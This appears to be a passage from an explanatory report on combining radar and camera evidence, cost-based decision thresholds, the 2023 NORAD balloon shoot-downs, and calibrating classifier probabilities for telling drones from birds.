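The rise from 1% to 30% also depends heavily on the two sensors making errors independently. A large flock of geese might return a strong radar echo and appear warm on the camera. If everything harmless that triggers the radar also triggers the camera, all 100 false alarms pass the second check, the probability stays just under 1%, and agreement between the sensors adds nothing. Partly shared errors matter more in practice. If the camera repeats 20 of the radar's 100 false alarms instead of two, and still confirms 90% of the real ones, the probability is about 4%.

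Measuring each sensor's error rate separately does not show whether the sensors' errors are independent or shared. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which is about AI systems that check claims, gives an example of two checkers that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, they wrongly agree on 0.5% of those claims. If their errors overlap as much as possible, they wrongly agree on 5%, ten times as many, even though each checker's own error rate is unchanged.

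AI models can make the same mistakes as one another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. These figures are for legal questions and do not carry over to radar. But the result is a good reason to doubt that several classifiers trained on similar data provide independent evidence.

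### Why missile warning uses two kinds of sensor

American missile warning relies on sensors that work on different physical principles. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction that rates the warning system by how much of the threatened area is covered by both infrared satellites and radars. Officials call this combination dual phenomenology. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* gives another example, in which a sensor that detects nuclear explosions confirms what an infrared sensor has tracked.

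Sensors that use different physics confirm each other better because they tend to have different causes of error. Sunlight on high clouds, the probable cause of the Soviet false alarm of 1983, can look like exhaust to an infrared sensor but returns no missile-like radar echo. The falling rocket body that worried Odom's callers in 1979 returned a radar echo but had no burning engine for a satellite to detect. Two satellites of the same design with the same view of the clouds would provide much weaker confirmation than a satellite and a radar.

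Sensors with nothing physical in common can still share an error introduced later in the chain. The faulty circuit of June 1980 could put false missiles on a screen however many kinds of sensor fed the system. Software that merges sensor data is another possible source of shared error. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, argue that Chinese research on merging missile-warning data with AI could weaken dual phenomenology, because a single fused verdict makes it harder to trace a detection back to separate sensors. Under time pressure, officers might rely on that verdict instead of asking whether two systems had reached it separately. Richter and Tom judge that China probably has no two-source requirement, but concede that outsiders can't be very confident about this. They suggest that separate AI assessments for each type of sensor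 would be one sign of such a requirement.

### Merging sources that partly depend on each other

Engineers have a standard method for merging estimates when they do not know how far the errors overlap. It applies to measurements such as position. Each sensor reports an estimate and a variance, which is the average squared error it expects. If the errors are independent, the merged variance *V* follows from the two sensors' variances *A* and *B*:

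1 ÷ *V* = 1 ÷ *A* + 1 ÷ *B*

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) takes two estimates that each have a variance of 1. The formula gives a merged variance of 0.5, so the software reports the position as more certain than either sensor alone could make it. If both sensors in fact made the same error, that extra certainty is false. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, warns that merging estimates in this way without knowing how their errors are related produces overconfidence. The cautious alternative is covariance intersection, which gives the sensors weights that add up to one:

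1 ÷ *V* = *w* ÷ *A* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *B*

In the example, this gives a variance of 1, so the software reports no gain from the second sensor. If each sensor's own variance is not understated, the method guarantees that the stated uncertainty is not too small, whatever the true overlap.

Covariance intersection can still improve an estimate when sensors have different strengths. Suppose a radar measures an object's distance with a variance of 1 and its sideways position with a variance of 100, and a camera has the reverse variances. With equal weights, the merged variance is about 2 in both directions. Assuming independence would give about 1.

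According to *State Estimation* (2026), the method is pessimistic because it treats all sources as totally correlated and wastes any independent information they contain. Software that merges alarms this way, by averaging the logarithms of the likelihood ratios with weights that add up to one, is similarly pessimistic. It combines the radar's 95 and the camera's 45 into a ratio between the two, and the probability never gets above 1%. Engineers would like a method for cases where they know something about the overlap. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes merging under complete ignorance as a mature subject, but merging with partial knowledge, such as a known source of "common noise", as an area of active research.

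For alarms, the best remedy is to measure how many of the radar's false alarms the camera repeats. At 100 false alarms a day, a month of records would be enough to do this fairly precisely, as long as somebody establishes what the objects were. Shared misses are much harder to measure, because the radar misses only about five intruders in 100 days and people may never find out about them.

### From probability to action

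A probability of 30% does not settle whether to act. That also depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *F* be the cost of acting needlessly against a harmless object and *M* the cost of failing to act against a real one. If the probability of an intruder is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which rearranges to:

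*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out a general form of this rule. Applied to two decisions about the same track, with invented costs, it gives different answers:

| Decision | *F* | *M* | Act above | Expected cost of acting at 30% | Expected cost of holding back at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a jet to look | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | 0.7 | 6 |
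| Fire over a city | 50 | 20 | 71% | 35 | 6 |

A needless flight wastes fuel and crew time, whereas a needless missile over a city could kill people. When both sensors flag the track, the commander should therefore send the jet but not fire. An alarm from the radar alone, at 0.94%, does not justify even the jet unless missing an intruder is more than about 105 times as bad as a wasted flight. If the camera repeats more than about 17 of the radar's 100 false alarms, the probability that a track flagged by both sensors is a real intruder falls below 4.8%, and sending the jet is no longer justified.

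The jet also serves as a third sensor. Suppose that pilots who reach an object recognise 90% of drones and mistake 5% of harmless objects for drones, and that their errors are independent of the other two sensors' errors. A pilot's report of a drone would raise the probability from 30% to 88%, above the threshold for firing. A report that it was not a drone would lower the probability to about 4%. A probability too low to justify firing can therefore still justify finding out more, if there is time.

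Elkan notes that it can be rational to act as if the less likely possibility were true, as when a bank refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. But with two classes, a standard classifier picks the more probable one. This amounts to a threshold of 50%, which is the right policy only if the two mistakes are equally harmful. When an operator sees the label "bird" on a track with a 30% chance of being a drone, the label rests on that assumption, even though nobody in the command decided that missing a drone is no worse than a false alarm.

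Missile warning systems already use different thresholds for different purposes. According to Hayes, the 2011 instruction allows more false reports when warning forces in a war zone of short-range missiles, because the missiles arrive so quickly that speed matters more than certainty. For warnings of a nuclear attack on the United States, it says there is "little room for error". Some of the same satellites feed both systems. A false alarm in the war zone may send soldiers into shelters, while a false warning of nuclear attack could help start a war. The instruction states that operators can adjust the rate of false reports but never eliminate them.

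### Uncertain inputs

The rule's inputs are often guesses, and base rates are the worst of them. If one track in 1,000 were an intruder instead of one in 10,000, agreement between the radar and an independent camera would mean an 81% probability of a real intruder, enough to fire. At one in 100,000, the probability would be 4.1%, too low even for the jet. A border command could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since the true rate changes with bird migration, weather and the course of a nearby war. Axelsson called his own base rates subjective and wanted future work to measure them. Until somebody does, it makes sense to calculate the probability for both a low and a high base rate. If both results fall on the same side of the threshold, the uncertainty does not affect the decision.

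A classifier can have a false base rate built in. Drones are rare, so developers may train the software on equal numbers of drones and other objects. If such a classifier gives a track a 90% chance of being a drone, that figure holds only if half of all objects in the sky are drones. Elkan derived a correction that adjusts the probability to the true base rate. If one object in 10,000 is a drone, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 9,999, a probability of less than 0.1%. The correction works only if the drones and birds at the border look like the ones in the training data.

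The harm assigned to each mistake is open to dispute in a different way, because the people who decide are seldom the people who suffer it. Residents under the flight path bear most of the harm from falling debris, while a minister may worry more about having ignored an armed drone. If somebody argues that the drone is heading for a hospital and that *M* should be 200 instead of 20, the threshold for firing drops from 71% to 20%, and the same 30% probability now justifies a missile. Sensors cannot resolve that argument, and leaving the harms unstated does not avoid it, since a commander who fires at 30% is behaving as if a miss were at least 2.3 times as bad as a needless shot.

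The simple rule also assumes that acting costs nothing when the object is real. Elkan warns against measuring the entries in a cost table from different baselines, which is an easy mistake to make in the jet example. The jet's fuel costs the same whether it finds a drone or a goose, so *M* must be the harm the flight would prevent minus the cost of flying. If a correct shot would do more harm than the intruder, *M* is negative and firing is not justified even when the intruder is certain to be real.

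Opponents who adapt can make every number in the calculation unreliable. If they fly more slowly to resemble birds, the radar's hit rate might drop from 95% to 50%. For commanders who act only when both sensors agree, 18% of alarms would still be real, so nothing would seem badly wrong, but 55% of intruders would now get through. Opponents can also release cheap decoys until the defenders run short of jets. C-UAS Hub's *Real-Time Threat Assessment with Imperfect Sensor Data* summarises a thesis by Fredrick Stanford that models the problem in two ways. One uses intelligence about where attacks are likely to set a separate alarm threshold for each location. In the other, attackers choose their targets to avoid detection, so the defender cannot treat the chance of attack at each location as fixed.

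### The balloons of February 2023

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. Two days later General Glen VanHerck, NORAD's commander, acknowledged that NORAD had not detected earlier Chinese balloons near or over North America, a failure he called a "domain awareness gap". Reporters had heard of four such flights. According to the Department of Defense transcript, *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (2023), intelligence agencies worked out afterwards that the balloons had been there. Until they did, anyone calculating NORAD's hit rate from its own records would have left these misses out.

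NORAD had been deliberately filtering slow objects out of its radar data, using what VanHerck called velocity gates, because otherwise birds, weather and other clutter would crowd the screen. Popular Science's *Why the US might be finding more unidentified flying objects* recalls an earlier example of the problem with such filtering, an activist's gyrocopter flight in 2015. After the Chinese balloon, NORAD adjusted the gates to let through slower objects with weaker echoes. In testimony to Canada's parliament, which openparliament.ca reproduces, NORAD's deputy commander said the change risked more false contacts, perhaps from birds or even windblown dust. In terms of the hit and false-alarm curve, NORAD had lowered its threshold, accepting more false alarms to catch more balloons.

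Detections rose within days. On 9 February ground radar picked up an object near Alaska. Fighters went up to identify it, and one shot it down the next day at 40,000 feet, according to Rev's *Pentagon holds briefing after downing flying object over Alaska Transcript* (2023). Another fighter shot down an object over Canada's Yukon on 11 February. That evening NORAD sent F-15s to investigate a radar contact near the Montana border. The pilots found nothing in the fading light, the radar lost the track, and NORAD called the contact an anomaly. Hours later an intermittent contact appeared further east. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object but had not confirmed this. On 12 February a fighter shot down the object over Lake Huron.

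VanHerck explained that night that the pilots could add little information because the objects were very small and drifted with the wind, while the jets passed them at hundreds of miles an hour. The Department of Defense's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023) records that he declined to call the objects balloons or attribute them to any country. He said fighters had previously gone up after radar tracks that turned out to be possible birds or weather, or that nobody ever explained. Visual inspection was weak evidence here, unlike in the invented example.

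On 16 February Biden said that the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or research institutions, and that nothing suggested they were Chinese or spying for anyone else. He also said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in objects in the sky: "We're now just seeing more of them", according to the White House's *Remarks on the United States Response to Unidentified Aerial Objects* (2023).

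NORAD had changed its filter without knowing the base rate of the objects the filter had been removing. Steven Armstrong, a NORAD official, later told Task & Purpose that the command had known about hobby and research balloons but had "no idea the extent and the numbers" (*After dubious shootdowns, NORAD now checks with balloon hobbyist groups*). NORAD now detects about a dozen hobby or weather balloons a week, or about five every three days. That rate suggests that three unexplained objects in three days needed no hostile explanation, although the comparison is rough because NORAD had changed its procedures by the time it arrived at this figure.

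That doesn't by itself make the shoot-downs wrong. Biden justified them on the grounds that the objects were a hazard to airliners and that officials could not rule out that they were spying. The first reason did not depend on who owned the balloons. The second is much weaker, because officials could say the same at almost any probability above zero. It justifies firing only if a needless shot has almost no downside. The downsides were fairly small. Before the Lake Huron shot, controllers cleared the airspace and the pilots checked for boats below. The missile used over Yukon cost about $400,000, while hobby balloons of the kind that may have been its target cost $12 to $200. VanHerck judged that none of the three objects posed a military threat. The government published no estimate of how likely they were to be surveillance craft or to hit an airliner, so outsiders cannot apply the cost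 rule to the decision.

At the briefing on 12 February, a reporter asked why officials had shot down three unknown objects so quickly when they had let a known Chinese balloon cross the country. Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary of defence, answered that the small objects, unlike the Chinese balloon, flew at heights where they might endanger airliners. Shooting down the Chinese balloon was also more dangerous, because it was up to 200 feet tall and carried equipment about the size of a small airliner, which could have fallen on people. Officials knew what the balloon was, but that did not make it safe to shoot down over land, and they had found ways to limit what it could observe in the meantime.

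Biden asked for sharper rules to separate dangerous objects from harmless ones, and said they would stay classified so that opponents could not use them to evade American defences. NORAD also adopted a much simpler check, and now looks at public websites where hobbyists track their balloons. In late April 2024 it matched an unknown radar track to one of these balloons and contacted the owner, who confirmed the launch, so no jet had to take off.

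## Checking that the classifier's probabilities are right

A commander who will send a jet at 5% but fire only above 71% needs percentages that can be taken literally. If a classifier gives a hundred tracks a score of 0.95 for "drone", about 95 of them should turn out to be drones. Statisticians call a classifier calibrated when its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies in this way. Neural networks, which most current classifiers use, are not automatically calibrated, and telling birds from drones is hard for them.

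### Why radar confuses birds and drones

Small drones and birds have similar radar cross-sections (a measure of how large an object appears to a radar), as *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) notes, and they fly at similar heights and speeds. Migrating birds are especially hard to tell from drones. Liu, Wu and Chen note in *Research on radar recognition technology for UAV target in migratory birds background* that both also hold a steady course, so a steady course does not distinguish a drone on a programmed route from a migrating flock.

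Propellers and wings add small frequency shifts to an echo, called micro-Doppler, which give the radar more information. *Bending-Aware Spectrogram Correlation for W-Band Quadcopter Detection* gives the example of a 67-millimetre blade turning 95 times a second. Its tip moves at about 40 metres a second, several times as fast as many small drones fly.

In *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band*, Rahman and Robertson (2018) flew three drones and four trained birds of prey past two radars in St Andrews, Scotland. The birds ranged from a 260-gram hawk owl to a 1.8-kilogram eagle. Drone propellers typically turn about 100 times a second, while the birds beat their wings at most about 10 times a second. The radars sampled too slowly to follow individual blades, but the propellers still produced a broad spread of frequencies that the birds did not.

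The conditions were favourable, however, because the targets stayed within about 170 metres. The blades of one drone returned an echo with about a thousandth of the power of the echo from its body (30 decibels weaker). An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. Other things being equal, a radar that could just detect that drone's body at 10 kilometres could detect its blades only within about 1.8 kilometres.

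Rahman and Robertson did not measure balloons, but a balloon has neither propellers nor wings, so the radar should detect no micro-Doppler from it. A lack of micro-Doppler is also consistent with a gliding bird, or with a drone too far away for the radar to detect its blades. For many distant tracks, then, the classifier should divide its probability among several possible objects, and those probabilities have to be right.

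### From raw numbers to scores

For each track, a neural network computes one raw number per class. A fixed formula called softmax then turns these numbers into scores by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total. For example, raw numbers of 5 for drone, 2 for bird and 0 for balloon become scores of about 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006.

The scores look like probabilities because they lie between zero and one and add up to one. Softmax gives any set of raw numbers these properties, even the outputs of an untrained network. The formula doesn't use any information about what the objects turned out to be.

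Training can also push the scores too high. It adjusts a network to raise the score of the correct class on each training example. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still raise those scores by making the network's outputs more extreme. In one of the paper's training runs, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities matched the actual frequencies less closely. Researchers in 2005 had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. The networks tested in the 2017 paper were more accurate but overconfident, and their scores typically differed from the actual frequencies by 4 to 10 percentage points.

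### Comparing scores with outcomes

To check a classifier, engineers run it on tracks that they kept out of its training and whose identity somebody has established. They group the tracks by score and compare each group's average score with the share of drones in it. In this invented example, they check 1,000 tracks:

| Score for drone | Tracks | Average score | Actual drones | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
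| Below 0.2 | 600 | 0.05 | 30 (5%) | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.40 | 60 (30%) | 10 points |
| Above 0.8 | 200 | 0.95 | 140 (70%) | 25 points |

A reliability diagram plots the average score along the bottom and the actual share up the side. The points of a well-calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Here two of the three points lie below it, so the classifier is overconfident. A commander who took a score of 0.95 literally would think the probability was far above the 71% threshold for firing over a city, but the true figure of 70% is just below it.

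The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average of the gaps weighted by the number of tracks in each group. In the example it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 25, or 7 percentage points. Someone who sees only this average would miss the 25-point gap in the group most likely to lead to a missile launch. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap and is meant for high-risk uses.

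Easy cases can make the average look even better. If the engineers added 99,000 obvious birds with accurate scores near zero, the expected calibration error would drop to 0.07 points, but every dangerous score would be as wrong as before. Most tracks near a border are harmless and many are obvious, so a low error on everyday traffic is weak evidence that the dangerous scores are accurate.

The result also depends on how the engineers group the scores. Suppose 100 tracks score 0.85 and 95 of them are drones, while another 100 score 0.95 and 85 are drones. If all 200 tracks are in one group, the average score is 0.90 and 90% are drones, so the two errors cancel and the gap is zero. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research showing that grouping tends to make the expected calibration error too low, and also uses the Brier score.

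The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a drone as 1 and anything else as 0, so lower is better. Imagine ten tracks, three of which are drones, and two classifiers:

- The first gives every track 0.3. Its calibration error is zero, and its Brier score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) ÷ 10, or 0.21.
- The second gives each drone 0.9 and everything else 0.1. Its calibration error is 10 points, but its Brier score is only 0.01.

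The second classifier is far more useful because a commander can't pick out the drones if every track has the same score. A classifier therefore has to tell objects apart as well as be calibrated. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) describes a drone detector that combines ordinary and infrared camera images. It tests separately whether the detector's confidence matches its accuracy and whether the detector's uncertainty identifies its mistakes.

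Researchers usually group cases by the score of the winning label, whatever that label is. For air defence, grouping by the score for "drone", as in the table, makes more sense. A classifier's scores for its winning labels could be accurate overall while its drone scores are badly wrong for tracks it labels "bird" with a 30% chance of a drone. The groups also need to be large, because with only 20 tracks in a group, chance alone can easily shift the observed share of drones by ten points.

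### Repairing the scores

Temperature scaling, the simplest fix, divides all the raw numbers by one constant, called the temperature, before softmax. With a temperature of 2, the raw numbers 5, 2 and 0 become 2.5, 1 and 0, and the scores change from 0.95, 0.05 and just under 0.01 to 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. Engineers choose the temperature that gives the best probabilities on a separate set of labelled examples. The label remains "drone" because dividing by a constant does not change which raw number is largest.

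Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on a network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories, and it cut the expected calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. On a network that identified 200 species of bird, the error fell from 9.19% to 1.85%. A more flexible method with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the first network's error to 25.49%, because it fitted accidental features of the small set of examples used to tune it. Temperature scaling uses one temperature for every input, so if a classifier is too sure about drones and not sure enough about balloons, it cannot correct both errors.

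Another fix is to train several networks separately and average their scores. If three networks give a track 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 for "drone", this ensemble reports 0.75. Disagreement among the networks is a useful warning, but agreement is less informative because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

*Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (Darling, Hesu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study of ensembles for drone detection at Sandia National Laboratories. The researchers generate artificial images in which they control the drone, the terrain, the weather and the time of day, and can add birds. They find the images for which the classifier's uncertainty is high, generate more like them, retrain the networks and measure again. Their preliminary result is that the classifier is less likely to be right when its uncertainty is high. They publish no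 figures, and have not yet worked out whether lighting, aircraft size or terrain causes the uncertainty.

The result suggests that ensemble disagreement could help operators choose which tracks to check again, but it does not show that classifications scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Darling and colleagues want certifiers to grade such evidence on a scale. In their example for robustness, the lowest of five levels is informal testing, the fourth requires statistical guarantees that hold across the intended conditions, and the fifth requires mathematical proof. A correlation alone is well below the fourth level. Darling and colleagues also leave open how uncertain a system should be before it alerts an operator or declines to classify, and whether military and civilian airspace need different limits.

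### Newer classifiers can be underconfident

Classifiers can no longer safely be assumed to be overconfident, as Guo and colleagues found them to be. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs. The newer ones were more accurate, but their confidence scores were too low. ConvNeXt, one of the newer ones, was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.094, or 9.4 percentage points. The older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time, with an error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the errors to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively, which left ConvNeXt slightly better calibrated.

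The researchers then degraded the photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and blur, at five levels of severity. The older classifiers became more overconfident as the images got worse. The newer ones started out underconfident, so the same drift towards overconfidence at first brought their confidence scores closer to their actual accuracy.

Recalibrating the scores beforehand removed that margin. For EVA, another of the newer classifiers, temperature scaling fitted on clean images increased the calibration error by 0.018 at the fourth level of severity and 0.034 at the fifth. Similarly, engineers who fit temperature scaling on clear-weather images for a camera system near an airport might make its scores less reliable in fog, when operators depend on them most.

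On four collections of medical images, however, calibration error rose along with classification error, as it had in older studies, and the repairs helped less on three of the four. Hekler and colleagues think the newer classifiers were resilient on ImageNet because they had been trained extensively on similar photographs. Labelled radar tracks of drones are much scarcer than web photographs, so a radar classifier probably has more in common with the medical ones. ImageNet results are therefore not a sound basis for judging whether a radar classifier is well or poorly calibrated.

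### Does better calibration improve decisions?

A calibrated probability is useful only if somebody compares it with a sensible threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, examined this with alerts about computer network break-ins. They trained two simple classifiers on a public set of labelled network records and simulated analysts who followed one of three rules. They treated a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which by the cost rule gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%.

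| Classifier | Rule for escalating an alert | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw score of 0.5 or more | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw score of 0.7 or more | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated probability of 9% or more | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Raw score of 0.5 or more | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
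| Random forest | Raw score of 0.7 or more | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Calibrated probability of 9% or more | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The third rule cut the cost by more than 80% for both classifiers. But it both calibrated the scores and lowered the threshold from 50% to 9%, and Chowdhury and Tanvir do not report what raw scores would have achieved with a 9% threshold. A lower threshold reduces misses even without calibration, so it may account for much of the gain. The rule also escalated every alert between 45% and 55% as a precaution against uncertainty, but this made no difference because the 9% threshold already escalated those alerts.

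Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that analysts do worse when they see uncalibrated confidence, but their simulation assumes that such analysts wait for a score of 0.7. Even with that assumption, the random forest's total cost was slightly lower than with the ordinary threshold. Their planned study of 40 people could test the assumption.

Attacks were also very common in the data, with more than 32,000 of them, so lowering the threshold could prevent many misses. On a border with one intruder a day, a lower threshold could prevent at most one miss a day, however many false alarms it added. The table still shows how badly a default threshold of 50% can perform when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

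### When a score of 0.99 means 1%

Even perfectly calibrated scores become wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose a classifier trained on data in which half the objects were drones gives an object a score of 0.99. At a border where one object in 10,000 is a drone, Elkan's correction reduces that score to about 0.01.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the general rule for any number of classes. Multiply each class's score by its share of objects in the real world, divide by its share in the training data, and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

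- Drone: 0.99 × 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.000198
- Anything else: 0.01 × 0.9999 ÷ 0.5 = 0.019998
- Corrected probability of a drone: 0.000198 ÷ (0.000198 + 0.019998) = 0.98%

With three classes, the correction can make the lowest-scoring class the most probable. For example, a classifier might be trained on equal numbers of drones, birds and balloons, then used where every 10,000 objects in the sky include 1 drone, 9,000 birds and 999 balloons. A track that scores 0.90 for drone, 0.08 for balloon and 0.02 for bird then has a 69% chance of being a bird, a 31% chance of being a balloon and about a 0.3% chance of being a drone.

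The corrected figure also depends heavily on the last decimals of the score. At the same border, a score of 0.99 becomes 1%, 0.999 becomes 9%, and 0.9999 becomes 50%. A screen that rounds scores to whole percentages would show both 0.999 and 0.9999 as 100%. Ordinary calibration checks can't distinguish these scores either. To confirm that 0.9999 is right, engineers would need tens of thousands of tracks with that score, because only about one in 10,000 of them should be something other than a drone.

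The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), which compares ways of repairing probabilities after such a change, states the assumption formally: the shares of the classes differ, but the probability of any given observation within a class stays the same. If developers trained the classifier on small four-rotor drones and on gulls in daylight, the assumption fails for a long-range drone with wings and one propeller, and for geese migrating at night, and adjusting the base rate cannot correct for the difference.

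The true base rate is often unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the unlabelled tracks. Their method corrects the scores using each class's share of the training data, averages the corrected scores to get new shares, and repeats with the new shares until they stop changing. They tested it on artificial data with a classifier trained on equal shares of each class. When one class made up 10% of the new data, the method estimated 14.7% on average. Correcting the scores with that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got with the true share.

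An error of almost five percentage points did little harm there, but it would badly distort the results for a class whose true share is 0.01%. If the method estimated the share of drones at 5%, it would convert a score of 0.99 to a probability of 84%. Unfamiliar objects would add to the error, since the method would have to count every balloon as a drone or a bird. The share of drones may also change from hour to hour during bird migration. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out that methods of this kind typically need a batch of new data and do not handle a share that changes continuously.

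For two classes, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) splits the probability into a part that depends only on how well the observation fits each class and a part that depends only on the base rate. A radar system could report the first part, for example "a drone is 99 times as likely as anything else to produce this echo". The command post could then apply its own base rate for that night, and change it without retraining the classifier.

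### Objects unlike any in the training data

A classifier trained only on drones and birds might give a track a probability of 0.5 for each because the echo is typical of both. It might also give 0.5 for each to a balloon that resembles neither. The first track needs another observation that can separate drones from birds, such as a closer look at its micro-Doppler. The balloon's probabilities are misleading because the classifier has no sound basis for an answer.

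The balloon might just as easily score 0.99 for one class. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites research that traces this problem to the rectified linear unit, a component of most modern networks that passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a network built from such units, the raw numbers eventually rise or fall in a straight line as an object moves further from the training data. Suppose that larger echoes count towards "drone", and that the biggest drone in the training data gets a raw number 2 higher for drone than for bird, for a score of 0.88. A balloon with a far larger echo might get a difference of 20, and a score above 0.99999999. Temperature scaling would hardly help, because the score would still be 0.99995 at a temperature of 2.

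One response is to add a separate test for unfamiliar inputs. The software can measure how far a track lies from the training examples, or how much an ensemble's predictions for it differ, and flag the track if the result exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar objects but also flags more familiar ones. If the test wrongly flags 5% of familiar objects, operators who follow 10,000 tracks a day will receive about 500 needless flags.

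Developers can also give the classifier a "none of these" output and train it on kites, balloons, debris and whatever else they can collect. It should then recognise more objects of those kinds, but it may still mistake a new kind of object for a drone if the object looks more like the drones than the kites. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes a system that flags drone radio signals unlike any known type, groups similar ones, and adds each group to the classifier as a new class. The system improves as unfamiliar objects recur, but it helps little the first time one appears, or with an object that emits no radio signal.

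Evidential methods build the difference between the two kinds of doubt into the network's output. Instead of a score, the network produces an amount of evidence for each class, which is zero or more. In the usual version, the software adds 1 to each amount and divides by the total to get probabilities. It also calculates the vacuity, or lack of evidence, by dividing the number of classes by the same total. With two classes, the results could be:

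| Track | Evidence for drone | Evidence for bird | Probability of drone | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo typical of both | 49 | 49 | 50% | 2% |
| Echo typical of neither | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |

An operator who saw only the probability could not tell these tracks apart. The vacuity shows that the classifier has plenty of evidence about the first and none about the second.

Several groups have applied the idea to drones and birds on radar. *Hierarchical Trustworthy Inference for UAV/Bird Classification Under Track Data Imprecision* (Li, Rosamilia and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence from an object's motion and its radar cross-section over successive stretches of a track. On real radar tracks, the method was more accurate and reliable than some leading alternatives. *Fast UAV Classification Based on Radar Trajectory Sequences* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses short tracks, gives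 older measurements progressively less weight, and reports fewer false alarms and misses on real data. Both projects aimed to separate drones from birds, so their success does not show that the vacuity would rise for a balloon.

*Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a summary from the British and American defence research programme DAIS, reports that evidential networks detected unfamiliar inputs in many applications, and that accuracy rose when the system left highly uncertain cases undecided. The tests used simulated and academic data, and DAIS acknowledges that the method still needs suitable military data.

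The network also learns how much evidence to report from the same training data as everything else, so nothing guarantees that it will report little for an object it has never processed. Claims for the method are sometimes modest for a similar reason. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) compares the calibration of raw, temperature-scaled and evidential outputs, but claims only that the evidential outputs rank the detector's errors well. By that standard, an operator should treat high vacuity as a reason to look again, not as the probability that the object is of an unknown kind.

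### Sets of labels with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, such as "drone or bird", and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. It works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. Engineers first choose an acceptable miss rate, say 5%, and take a number of labelled tracks that they did not use for training. For each track they calculate a misfit, which is 1 minus the score of the correct label. They then sort the misfits from smallest to largest and pick the one at position *k*. With *N* tracks and a miss rate of *ε*:

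*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up

With 99 tracks and a miss rate of 5%, *k* is 95. Suppose the 95th misfit is 0.80. The system then includes every label with a misfit of 0.80 or less, which means a score of at least 0.20. A track that scores 0.55 for drone, 0.40 for bird and 0.05 for balloon gets the set "drone or bird", while one that scores 0.95 for drone and 0.05 for bird gets only "drone".

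*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses this kind of guarantee to decide when to alert a flight-test crew, with a miss rate that the user chooses. *Inductive Conformal Prediction Enhanced LSTM-SNN Network* (2024) applies conformal prediction to airport radar data on birds and drones, and attaches a measure of confidence to each identification at a chosen level, such as 98%.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new track and the labelled ones must be equally likely to have arrived in any order. A track from the same radar in the same season may come close to meeting this condition. The condition fails if engineers collected the labelled tracks in summer and the new one arrives during the autumn migration, or if an opponent changes how the drones fly. The system will still mark its sets "95%", but the true rate could be anything.

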